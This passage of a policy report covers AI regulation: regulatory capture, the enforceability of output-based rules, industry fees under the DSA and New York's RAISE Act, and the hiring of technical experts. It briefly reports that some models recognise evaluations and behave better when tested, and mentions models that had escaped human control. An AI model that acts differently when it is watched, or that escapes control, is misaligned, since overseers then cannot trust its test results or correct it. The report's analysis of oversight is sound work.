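Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), looked for these mechanisms in American AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts in the EU and UK. The researchers did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

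Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Influence through the media came up in 7, as did the social or technical status of people in the industry. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. This is close to what Hakenes and Schnabel described. Information overload came up only once, in reference to the many industry comments on a government framework for managing AI risk.

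Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that its influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger that Stigler had emphasised. One thought the idea made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway. Regulation can also fail without capture. Another interviewee said that technology companies had broken some existing rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

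The counts show how many experts thought a mechanism important, not how far it changed any rule. The interviews also took place before the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, so they reveal little about the capture of inspectors. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in news articles about major AI events, most often attempts to shape public debate or get round the law, and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the instances fall into 27 established patterns. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but a count of attempts does not establish capture under the stricter definition used by Wei and colleagues,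 which also requires the influence to produce a policy that harms the public interest.

### The case against fatalism

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to blaming capture whenever regulation fails, and treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from it. In the example, a fully captured inspector leaves the expected rent at 2, but the developer still installs the safeguard. If the safeguard is worth 12 to the public and the regulator allows 6 for it, the public is 6 better off than without it.

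Others who take Stigler seriously hold a similar view. A contributor to ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, said it was an overstatement that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even useful rules can favour large companies. Drug trials and the American banking reforms of 2010, for example, impose costs that small firms struggle to bear.

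In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same theory. Dickinson argues that courts should mostly apply existing law on fraud, injury and contract, because legislators know too little about new technology and large technology companies will shape any special rules for it. This would give lobbyists fewer new rules to influence, but it would not remove the information gap. A person harmed by an AI system would still have to prove that the system caused the harm, often with records that the company holds.

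The remedies in the book edited by Carpenter and Moss are more useful to somebody running an agency. According to the Tobin Project, which sponsored the book, they include independent experts and official "devil's advocates" within agencies. Both address capture by complexity, which rules against bribery do not address. Unlike the embarrassed regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, a devil's advocate has permission to say that an argument makes no sense.

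### Rules that developers cannot game

Even an independent regulator can write a rule that developers know how to get round. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* which rules are enforceable when the regulator sees only a sample of a model's behaviour and the provider knows much more. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that sets how much it can charge based on its test results. A rule is enforceable if some set of licences makes entry profitable for every provider that complies and unprofitable for every provider that doesn't.

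Suppose a rule requires that fewer than 10% of a model's answers be harmful. The regulator charges a fee of 90, picks a test answer at random, and lets the provider earn 100 if the answer is harmless and nothing if it is harmful. A provider whose model has a harmful-answer rate of h expects to earn 100(1 − h), which is more than the fee only if h is below 10%. The regulator doesn't need to know h, because the provider knows it and stays out if it is too high.

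This scheme can fail when there is a second requirement. Suppose the rules require that fewer than 10% of answers leak personal data and fewer than 10% give dangerous instructions. One model leaks data in 16% of its answers and gives dangerous instructions in a separate 2%. Another leaks data in 2% and gives dangerous instructions in a separate 16%, so both models fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random averages 9% for each kind of harm and passes without improving either model.

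Singh and colleagues proved that a rule is enforceable in their sense if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a closed, convex set. The set is convex if any random mixture of failing distributions also fails, and closed if it includes its boundary, so that a model exactly at the limit fails. A single limit on harmful answers meets this condition, but a checklist usually doesn't, because a provider can fail it in several ways and a mixture of those failures may pass.

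The regulator can close the loophole by treating all such mixtures as failures. In the example, it would have to require the two kinds of harm to total less than 10%. But that would exclude a provider with 6% of each, which meets the original rule, so the regulator has to decide whether excluding compliant providers is worse than leaving the loophole open.

Despite the loophole, the mixed service does limit the average number of leaks and dangerous answers, but that average offers little protection if an attacker can keep asking until the weaker model replies. A regulator with access to the provider's systems could discover that there are two models and test each one, so the theorem also supports looking beyond outputs. It further assumes that providers want to make money, know how their models perform, and supply test results that reflect ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it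 recognises a test would undermine the last assumption.

### When disclosure stops helping

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that models that recognise tests also weaken the usual remedy for information asymmetry, which is to make the firm disclose more. Rost compared six oversight arrangements and ordered them by how far the AI system's capabilities exceed the overseer's. COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is at the low end. It predicts little better than untrained volunteers, and the main reason outsiders cannot check it is that its method is a trade secret. If a court forced the company to disclose the method, any competent statistician could assess it.

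The most capable general-purpose models are especially hard to oversee. Some can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and training logs does not solve this. Oversight is harder still when the system takes part in it, as when a Claude model graded how much of Anthropic's research Claude had done. In such cases, more disclosure gives the overseer more material but no independent way to judge it.

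Rost's evidence for this pattern is thin. One analyst made all 36 ratings, six for each arrangement, using a framework they had developed. The arrangements for the most capable models are also among the newest, and some are voluntary, so they may be weak because of their design. Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the two explanations and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

The ratings also suggest that institutional design matters more for the ability to correct or halt a system than for the ability of affected people to understand and contest its decisions. An overseer with the legal power to suspend a model's use can still do so without following the model's reasoning.

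## Funding oversight through industry fees

The AI Office and CAISSI are funded from general public budgets, so they compete for money with every other use of taxes. Many older regulators instead charge the firms they regulate a supervisory fee, or industry levy, to cover the cost of supervising them. AI developers could afford such a fee. IFP estimates that a full-sized CAISSI would cost $84 million a year, about 0.35% of what Anthropic alone spends annually on staff and compute. The difficulties are dividing the cost among firms and keeping the overseer independent of the firms that fund it.

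### Who pays

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, charges a fee only to the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the fee among these services' special duties, along with risk assessments and independent audits. ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*), and the Commission classed the chatbot as a search engine because it can answer by searching the web.

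OpenAI is subject to an EU supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act (DSA), but the EU can spend the money only on DSA work, not on having the AI Office test OpenAI's models. The AI Act has no similar annual fee for model providers. The DSA fee also does not apply to a firm that runs its operations on AI but has few consumers, however much oversight it needs.

New York has included an industry fee in its AI law, the RAISE Act. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must pay "pro rata shares" of all direct and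 indirect costs of administering the law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it.

A developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. This ban matters more than the fines. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. That comes to $365,000 a year, which would be very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The office can also add an amount equal to any unpaid share.

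Britain also uses a revenue threshold for the fees that fund online safety regulation. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, collects fees from providers with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue, but exempts them if less than £10 million of that revenue comes from the UK. These thresholds spare small firms, but a firm just below a threshold pays nothing even if it takes as much work to supervise as one just above it.

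### User numbers and the 0.05% cap

The DSA fee starts from the Commission's estimate of what supervision will cost next year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) divides that sum among services by their size and the number of days for which they were designated. In simplified form, a service's share before any cap is

share = C × (u × t) ÷ (the sum of u × t over all services)

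where C is the estimated cost, u reflects the service's monthly users in the EU, and t is the fraction of the year for which it was designated. ChatGPT's new obligations start only at the end of December, so almost none of 2026 counts, and 2027 is the first year for which its share could be large.

Each provider's fee is capped at 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. A firm that made a profit of €60 billion pays at most €30 million. A firm that made a loss pays nothing, even if it has just as many users. The other providers then cover the shortfall, up to their own caps.

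Suppose three providers have equal numbers of users and supervision costs €30 million, so each starts with a share of €10 million. The first made a profit of €60 billion, the second made €10 billion and the third lost money. The third pays nothing, the second reaches its cap at €5 million, and the first pays the remaining €25 million. If supervision cost €45 million instead, the first two would pay €30 million and €5 million, and no provider would pay the remaining €10 million. The fee can never raise more than 0.05% of the combined profits of the profitable providers.

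The profit-based cap on the fee mattered even before any AI developer was subject to the fee. Amazon made a net loss of $2.7 billion in 2022, so its cap for the first round, in 2023, was zero. Meta complained that loss-making companies could pay nothing even if they had many users or placed a greater burden on the regulator.

A fee cap based on profit is a bigger problem with AI developers, which can run at a loss for years while they build the models that most need supervision. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025. Its fee would be capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, as Chandler notes in *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*, so another loss in 2026 would reduce its 2027 fee to zero. Google and Microsoft would then help pay for supervising ChatGPT, although Microsoft's Bing has only 119 million declared EU users. A profitable developer also lowers its cap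 by €500,000 for every extra €1 billion it records as an expense, including spending on compute.

### Why the General Court annulled the fee

The first round of fees came to €45.2 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024). Meta and TikTok challenged their shares, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them.

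The dispute was about how to count users. Providers had used different methods, and some withheld their data or claimed it was confidential. The Commission therefore estimated each provider's users with a common method, based on data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached the method to each company's fee decision. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the providers' own figures or asked for better ones.

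The General Court (2025) accepted that the Commission could use a common counting method. Each service's fee depends on its size relative to the others, so inconsistent counts would have been unfair. But the method largely determines what each company pays, so the court held that it belonged in a delegated act. For this type of general rule, the Commission must consult national experts, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by attaching the method to individual decisions.

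The Commission replied that a detailed rule might need updating every year and could expose companies' confidential data. The court found neither argument convincing, since the published method contained no such data. It did not decide whether the resulting user counts were accurate, or whether it was lawful to make profitable companies cover the shares of loss-making ones. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, therefore called the companies' wins procedural.

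The Commission kept the money for the time being. The court left the annulled decisions in force until the Commission fixed the fault, within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. It reasoned that the companies still owed a fee in principle, and that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise them.

The Commission appealed, so those 12 months did not start in September 2025 and it had no September 2026 deadline for adopting a new method. It filed its appeal in the Meta case on 20 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and the TikTok judgment is also under appeal. In August 2026, Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* described the lack of a clear method as a continuing problem, particularly for smaller and hybrid services that may be close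 to the 45 million threshold.

By March 2026, companies had eleven cases pending over fees from three successive years, but every provider had still paid its latest bill on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). A legislature designing an AI fee could avoid much of this dispute by putting the method for counting users in the law and requiring firms to pay while they appeal. Counting users would be harder for AI models than for social networks, since many people use a model through another company's product and may not know who made it.

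### Turnover, compute or hours

Firms that make losses still pay a fee based on turnover, a company's total sales. EU financial supervisors already charge such a fee to technology companies that provide critical services to banks, and the companies' turnover figures should be audited, according to the regulation reproduced by Springlex (2024). A Commission text published by the Austrian Parliament describes another, for firms that report data on securities trades. Each firm's fee must cover the cost of supervising it and be proportionate to its turnover.

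A compute-based fee would instead depend on how much compute each developer uses for training. The table divides a €50 million bill among three hypothetical developers with the same number of users.

| Developer | Turnover | Profit or loss | Share of training compute | Fee by users, with the DSA cap | Fee by turnover | Fee by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a technology group | €300bn | €60bn profit | 40% | €30m | €42.7m | €20m |
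| B, a large AI laboratory | €50bn | €10bn loss | 50% | €0 | €7.1m | €25m |
| C, a small AI laboratory | €1bn | €1bn loss | 10% | €0 | €0.14m | €5m |

The DSA design leaves €20 million unpaid. The turnover fee raises the full sum but charges A mostly for advertising, phones and other businesses that have little to do with its models. Counting only AI sales would be fairer in principle, but A would have to decide how much of the revenue from a search engine with AI answers comes from AI. It would have a strong incentive to choose a low figure.

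B pays the largest compute fee because it trains the most, but C pays 0.5% of its turnover, ten times B's rate. Compute is an obvious base for a fee because the AI Act and the RAISE Act both use it to identify the models that need stricter rules. But turnover appears in audited accounts, while an overseer would often have to rely on the company's own figure for training compute. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so the fee would fall even if the risk did not. Counting compute used for safety tests would also discourage testing.

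Revenue is therefore the better basis for dividing the cost, with training compute used to decide which developers pay. The RAISE Act uses both to determine which developers it covers but does not define a pro rata share. If the Act's new office cost $10 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million. That is about 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. Basing shares on revenue would remove that difference, and the office could use its rulemaking power to settle the question.

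An overseer can also charge for the hours it spends on a firm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, charged $318 an hour in the 2025 financial year for work such as reviewing applications, as well as an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating power reactor. At that hourly rate, a model review that took 147 staff-weeks of 40 hours would cost about $1.9 million. Developers of complicated models would pay for the extra work of reviewing them, but they might then resist useful questions because each one added to the bill. Hourly charges can also deter newcomers, and Congress has ordered a reduced rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs, set at $148 an hour from October 2025.

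### Who sets the total

Under the DSA, the Commission estimates its costs and publishes the estimate before billing providers. The total rose from €45.2 million in 2023 to €58.2 million in 2024 (also reported by Euronews, 2025), then fell to €54.8 million in 2025. Providers can comment on their provisional bills but do not negotiate the Commission's budget. The Commission must publish what it actually spent, and any surplus reduces a later estimate.

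This income has paid for a larger team than the AI Office has for enforcement. In 2025, the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff worked on the supervisory tasks the fee covers, almost twice the AI Office's enforcement staff, which is 72 on a generous count. Two-thirds of the 138 were contract agents, who cost the Commission an average of about €127,000 each, compared with €238,000 for officials and temporary agents. The largest item outside staff costs was €5 million for expertise from the EU's intellectual property office, while only €1 million went to the Commission's centre for studying algorithms.

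The Commission collected €58.2 million for 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because its 80 recruits arrived later than planned. Staff costs were 28% below the forecast. A regulator funded by an AI levy could face the same delay, particularly if it had to hire scarce engineers.

Drug companies that pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also help set its review goals. In 1992, Congress allowed the agency to charge companies for reviewing new drugs, and the FDA in return accepted target dates for its decisions. It now renegotiates those goals with industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. In the 2026 financial year, the fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

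The fees let the FDA hire reviewers, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office. But the deadlines may have made some decisions worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the two months before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew one of these drugs for safety reasons were 5.5 times those for drugs approved at other times. This estimate was very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

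*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems, including severe warnings and withdrawals. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern. The paper also found signs that deadlines cut short the late stages of discussion, when reviewers consult outside advisers and decide how to warn patients.

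Faster approval also helps patients who need the drug. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that it saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took at most about 56,000. By those estimates, faster approval did more good than harm. An AI regulator should still be wary of copying the deadlines, because one dangerous model could do far more harm than one bad drug. It could promise to start reviews promptly and publish its waiting times without promising a decision by a fixed date.

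### Does the overseer come to depend on the firms?

The main objection to fees is that a regulator will go easy on the firms that pay its salaries. Evidence from American banking is good reason to take this seriously. A bank can choose a national or a state charter, and its choice determines which supervisor receives its fees. A supervisor that is too strict can therefore lose a bank and its fees.

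*Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2018) found that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid them higher fees, and that those banks took more risk. The best-known case is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks. A US Senate investigation found that one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue between 2003 and 2008. Examiners repeatedly identified serious problems at the bank, but the agency did little to make it fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

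Other evidence suggests that lenient supervision also has causes besides fees. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed some of the gap to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and their smaller resources, and found no support for explanations based on supervisors' self-interest.

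Bank supervisors are vulnerable because banks can choose who supervises them, but an AI fee can remove that choice. A provider with enough EU users cannot pick a different supervisor for its duties as a very large service under the Digital Services Act, and a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York without paying the state. Companies that moved elsewhere to avoid these fees would have to give up the market, although several American states could still compete for developers by offering weaker rules.

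The overseer's income should also not fall when it loses one payer. The DSA formula largely achieves this by setting the total first and then dividing it among providers. When the Commission ended the special designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in 2025, it lost a source of fees but could still recover its costs from the remaining providers. This protection fails only when the remaining providers reach their profit-based fee caps, which is another reason to prefer turnover as a base.

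Congress protects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission differently, by setting its budget and then requiring it to recover nearly all of that budget from fees. The agency therefore earns nothing extra by being lenient to one reactor owner. But Congress can still cut the budget for political reasons, and the industry can lobby for cuts that would also lower its fees. An overseer that keeps its own fees avoids that risk but needs stricter checks on its spending, such as the DSA's annual cost report.

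An AI levy would have few payers under any of these designs. If a developer that paid 40% of the bill left the market, the others' bills would rise by two-thirds, giving them a strong reason to demand a smaller overseer. A public reserve that covered the lost fees for a year or two would give the overseer time to finish its cases before the remaining developers pressed for cuts.

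## Hiring and borrowing technical experts

An overseer can have enough money and still lack staff. The European Commission spent less than it had collected in platform fees for 2025, partly because recruits arrived late. Jobs testing the most capable AI models are among the hardest to fill. An overseer can employ testers itself or borrow them from universities and companies.

| Route | What the overseer pays | Main drawback |
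|---|---|---|
| Permanent post on the ordinary pay scale | Salary and pension | Companies pay several times as much |
| Special pay scale | A higher salary for scarce skills | Needs approval from a finance ministry or legislature |
| Fixed-term contract | Salary, then the cost of recruiting again | People start looking for their next job early |
| Secondment from a company | Anything from nothing to the full salary | The expert goes back to the company |
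| Academic posting | Usually the university salary | Few academics have trained the largest models |
| Advisory panel | Fees and expenses | Members work part-time and decide nothing |

Special pay scales have a precedent in the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Congress let it pay above the general federal scale from 2002, after about a third of its staff had left in three years. No public scale will match the seven-figure packages that Transformer found common among technical staff at the top AI companies. But a higher scale can still attract people who would accept a large pay cut, though not an enormous one, to do public work.

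### AISI and the AI Office

The British government set up AISI in 2023 and freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs paying between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure combined an ordinary civil service salary of £68,770 with a technical allowance of £76,230, so AISI could double an engineer's pay without changing the pay scale for everybody else. It can also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. It has hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, now its chief technology officer, who had worked at OpenAI.

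The AI Office had a much harder time hiring in 2025. Its advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed, but the pay scale was rigid. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and many European AI experts had already moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The office still recruited some strong people, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two of its staff left for AISI that year, so the two overseers were partly competing for the same people.

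AISI had an easier task in one respect, because it had no law to enforce. An office that can fine companies needs to show that its investigators were properly appointed and have no conflicts of interest. That justifies some formality, but not the delay in appointing the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, who guides its testing of general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024, and Euronews found the post still empty the following May. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, was appointed only in late July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By then the post had been open for about 19 months, and the rules on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year.

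The office's next round of hiring has some of the same problems. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 contract posts for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals during 2027, if the budget allows. Candidates had to apply by 8 September 2026 and must also register in a separate EU database. They may have to sit computer-based tests, and they then wait for a suitable vacancy. They still have to be EU citizens and know two EU languages.

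Contracts start at one year and can be extended to a total of six. An engineer might therefore have to give up a permanent job for one guaranteed year, and those who stay will reach the limit when they know the work best. The technical criteria are more flexible, as the call sets a minimum number of years' experience for lawyers but not for technologists. It is also open to specialists in areas from model security to interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

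National balance does not appear to be a strict formal requirement. In another vacancy notice, the European Commission (2026) encouraged applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but reserved no posts and promised to choose on merit. András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, told Transformer that the pressure for balance was probably an unspoken political wish and that he did not think any fixed rule required it. If he is right, the Commission could relax it for hard-to-fill technical posts without changing the law.

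The Commission has also borrowed expertise through a 60-member Scientific Panel, which it appointed on 1 June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The panel advises on testing methods and on which models need stricter rules, and it can formally alert the AI Office to a serious risk. At least 80% of its members must come from the EU or a few associated countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, which leaves room for people the office could not employ. Ten members have other nationalities, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy.

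Members serve renewable two-year terms, mostly alongside academic jobs, so the panel can tell the office whether a test is sound but can't spend three months investigating a company. It can meet at short notice, as it did on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped human control. The European Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, which matter because some of the most useful members work closely with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models with their developers' cooperation. The Commission's list still included Abate in November, and a second opinion is less useful if the adviser who receives it also helped to write it.

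### Secondments

A secondment is a temporary posting of a firm's employee to a public body, or the reverse. In Britain, the employee normally stays on the firm's payroll, and the government department reimburses some or all of the salary. Civil service rules allow such postings for up to two years without open competition, and the secondee must follow the civil service code of conduct.

The main American scheme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, is narrower. It lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. Companies are not eligible, so CAISI could use the act to borrow a professor but not an Anthropic engineer. A posting lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more, and the agency and the home institution negotiate who pays.

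The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, relies heavily on this scheme. Its inspector general calculated in 2013 that each borrowed academic cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee, partly because universities often paid more than the federal government. Some borrowed academics run whole divisions and help decide who receives grants, but they are not allowed to handle applications from their own universities.

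The US Defense Department has a separate exchange programme for company employees, and its rules are a useful guide to what a seconded employee should see and decide. The company continues to pay the employee's salary. The employee may not see trade secrets or other confidential information that would be commercially valuable to the company, and needs a written request to do work reserved for government officials. At an AI overseer, the restriction on confidential information would exclude most casework, because one laboratory's unreleased test results are valuable to every other laboratory. A secondee could still build testing tools, teach staff how companies train models, and explain what a technical document leaves out.

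In the best-documented postings from AI companies, people help governments use AI rather than oversee it. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer, to advise it on adopting new technology. The US government's Tech Force programme, launched that December, lets partner companies such as OpenAI and xAI nominate managers to work in federal agencies while on leave. Meta has given $1 million for a fellowship that places AI engineers in the British government to build public services. Such postings create a different risk, because a department that depends on a company's engineers may become reluctant to see that company punished.

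British tax policy shows how a secondment can go wrong. The Treasury needed help developing new tax rules, including a lower rate for profits from patents, so it borrowed staff from the accountancy firm KPMG. KPMG then advertised its staff's role in drafting the rules to sell clients advice on exploiting them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the practice in 2013, and noted that the four largest accountancy firms had about four times as many specialists in one important area as the tax authority.

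Who pays a secondee's salary matters less than what the secondee expects afterwards. Even if the overseer reimburses the laboratory in full, a secondee who expects a promotion and more shares on returning there has good reason to avoid displeasing their employer. Someone who resigns, sells their shares and joins the overseer as an employee is a safer choice, although they too may hope to return to the industry.

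### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The movement of people between regulators and the firms they regulate is called the revolving door. It could make officials lenient because they hope for a job, or strict because they want to show future employers their skill.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of roughly 35,000 American bank regulators from their published CVs and compared moves into and out of regulation with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was heavy, the opposite of what would be expected if they had been trading leniency for jobs. The researchers thought that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules, which fits the idea of "regulatory schooling". This still gives regulators a reason to favour complicated rules that make their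 knowledge more valuable. The study also found that more regulators left during booms and that highly educated ones were staying for shorter periods. Both findings are bad signs for an overseer of AI-run firms that is hiring during a boom.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how hard the lawyers had pushed by the share of investors' losses recovered as damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the chief executive was a defendant. On average, lawyers who later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. They found some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

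In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) analysed more than a million decisions by the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners who later went to work for a law firm had granted about 13 to 18% more patents to that firm's clients than would otherwise be expected. They had also been more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the extra patents they granted attracted fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

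The different results probably have a lot to do with who could see the work. An SEC lawyer argues a case in public against a skilled opponent, often from the kind of firm that might offer a job, so losing on purpose would make the lawyer less attractive to hire. A patent examiner decides mostly alone, and nobody may ever look closely at a patent that should not have been granted, so a favour is easy to do and hard to detect.

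The patent study could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, while the study of bank regulators compared flows of people across states. Those flows would not reveal whether a generally strict regulator spared one favoured bank.

No similar study exists for AI overseers, but AISI's work has elements of both jobs. An evaluator who finds a way round a model's safeguards and publishes it under their own name gains a reputation that every laboratory will value. If the same evaluator privately decides not to pursue a worrying result, the company benefits and nobody else knows. There are so few leading laboratories that the company is likely to be a possible future employer of anyone who tests its models. An overseer should therefore worry most about decisions to drop a concern, and require a second person to approve them.

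### How CAISSI lost its leaders in 2026

CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mainly from its own government. It had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But in April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of director after four days. A Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk said the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, citing sources who said Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead. If the Post's account is right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that made Burns a strong candidate.

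Fall, a former Energy Department official, left in July after three months. The Commerce Department said Fall had stepped down, but Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well. The head of CAISSI's parent agency then took over as acting director. ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

In June, officials told CAISSI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Under the order, the Treasury and two security agencies were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISSI keep publishing where possible because outside researchers and companies use its findings.

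CAISSI kept publishing after the June order, although some reports say it stopped altogether. The publications page of NIST, its parent agency, lists assessments of three Chinese models released after the order. One of these, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), is a joint review with AISI. CAISSI has also issued guidance on handling AI incidents, and the public can comment on another draft until February 2027, according to NIST. Khanna complained, however, that its reviews of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. CAISSI also publishes little about the American models it tests. This problem predates the June order, since its main published tests of American models date from 2024.

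By October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed the news to The Information, which quoted a White House official as saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Critics told ABC News that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

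The second view has some force, because CAISSI had little influence in its existing position. It appears to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the administration restricted it, but Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, in which the test results mattered little. Moving CAISSI closer to those advisers might get its results read, but it would also leave fewer people able to publish a result that the advisers disliked. AISI is close to government too, since Leung also advises the prime minister. The difference in 2026 was that AISI's findings kept appearing in the companies' own safety documents.

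### Safeguards and warning signs

A recusal rule, which keeps officials off cases in which they have an interest, could have dealt with Burns's past at Anthropic. American law already makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Recruits from a laboratory should sell their shares in it or stay out of its cases. Recusal can leave an overseer short of staff if too many of its people come from one place. If four of its ten testers used to work at Anthropic, only six can review Anthropic's next model. This is one reason to recruit from several laboratories and from universities.

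Cooling-off periods delay a move from the overseer to a firm it has supervised. Most American officials may take a job with such a firm immediately, as long as they do not lobby their old agency about certain matters. The rule for senior bank examiners is stricter and bans them for one year from working for a bank they have recently examined.

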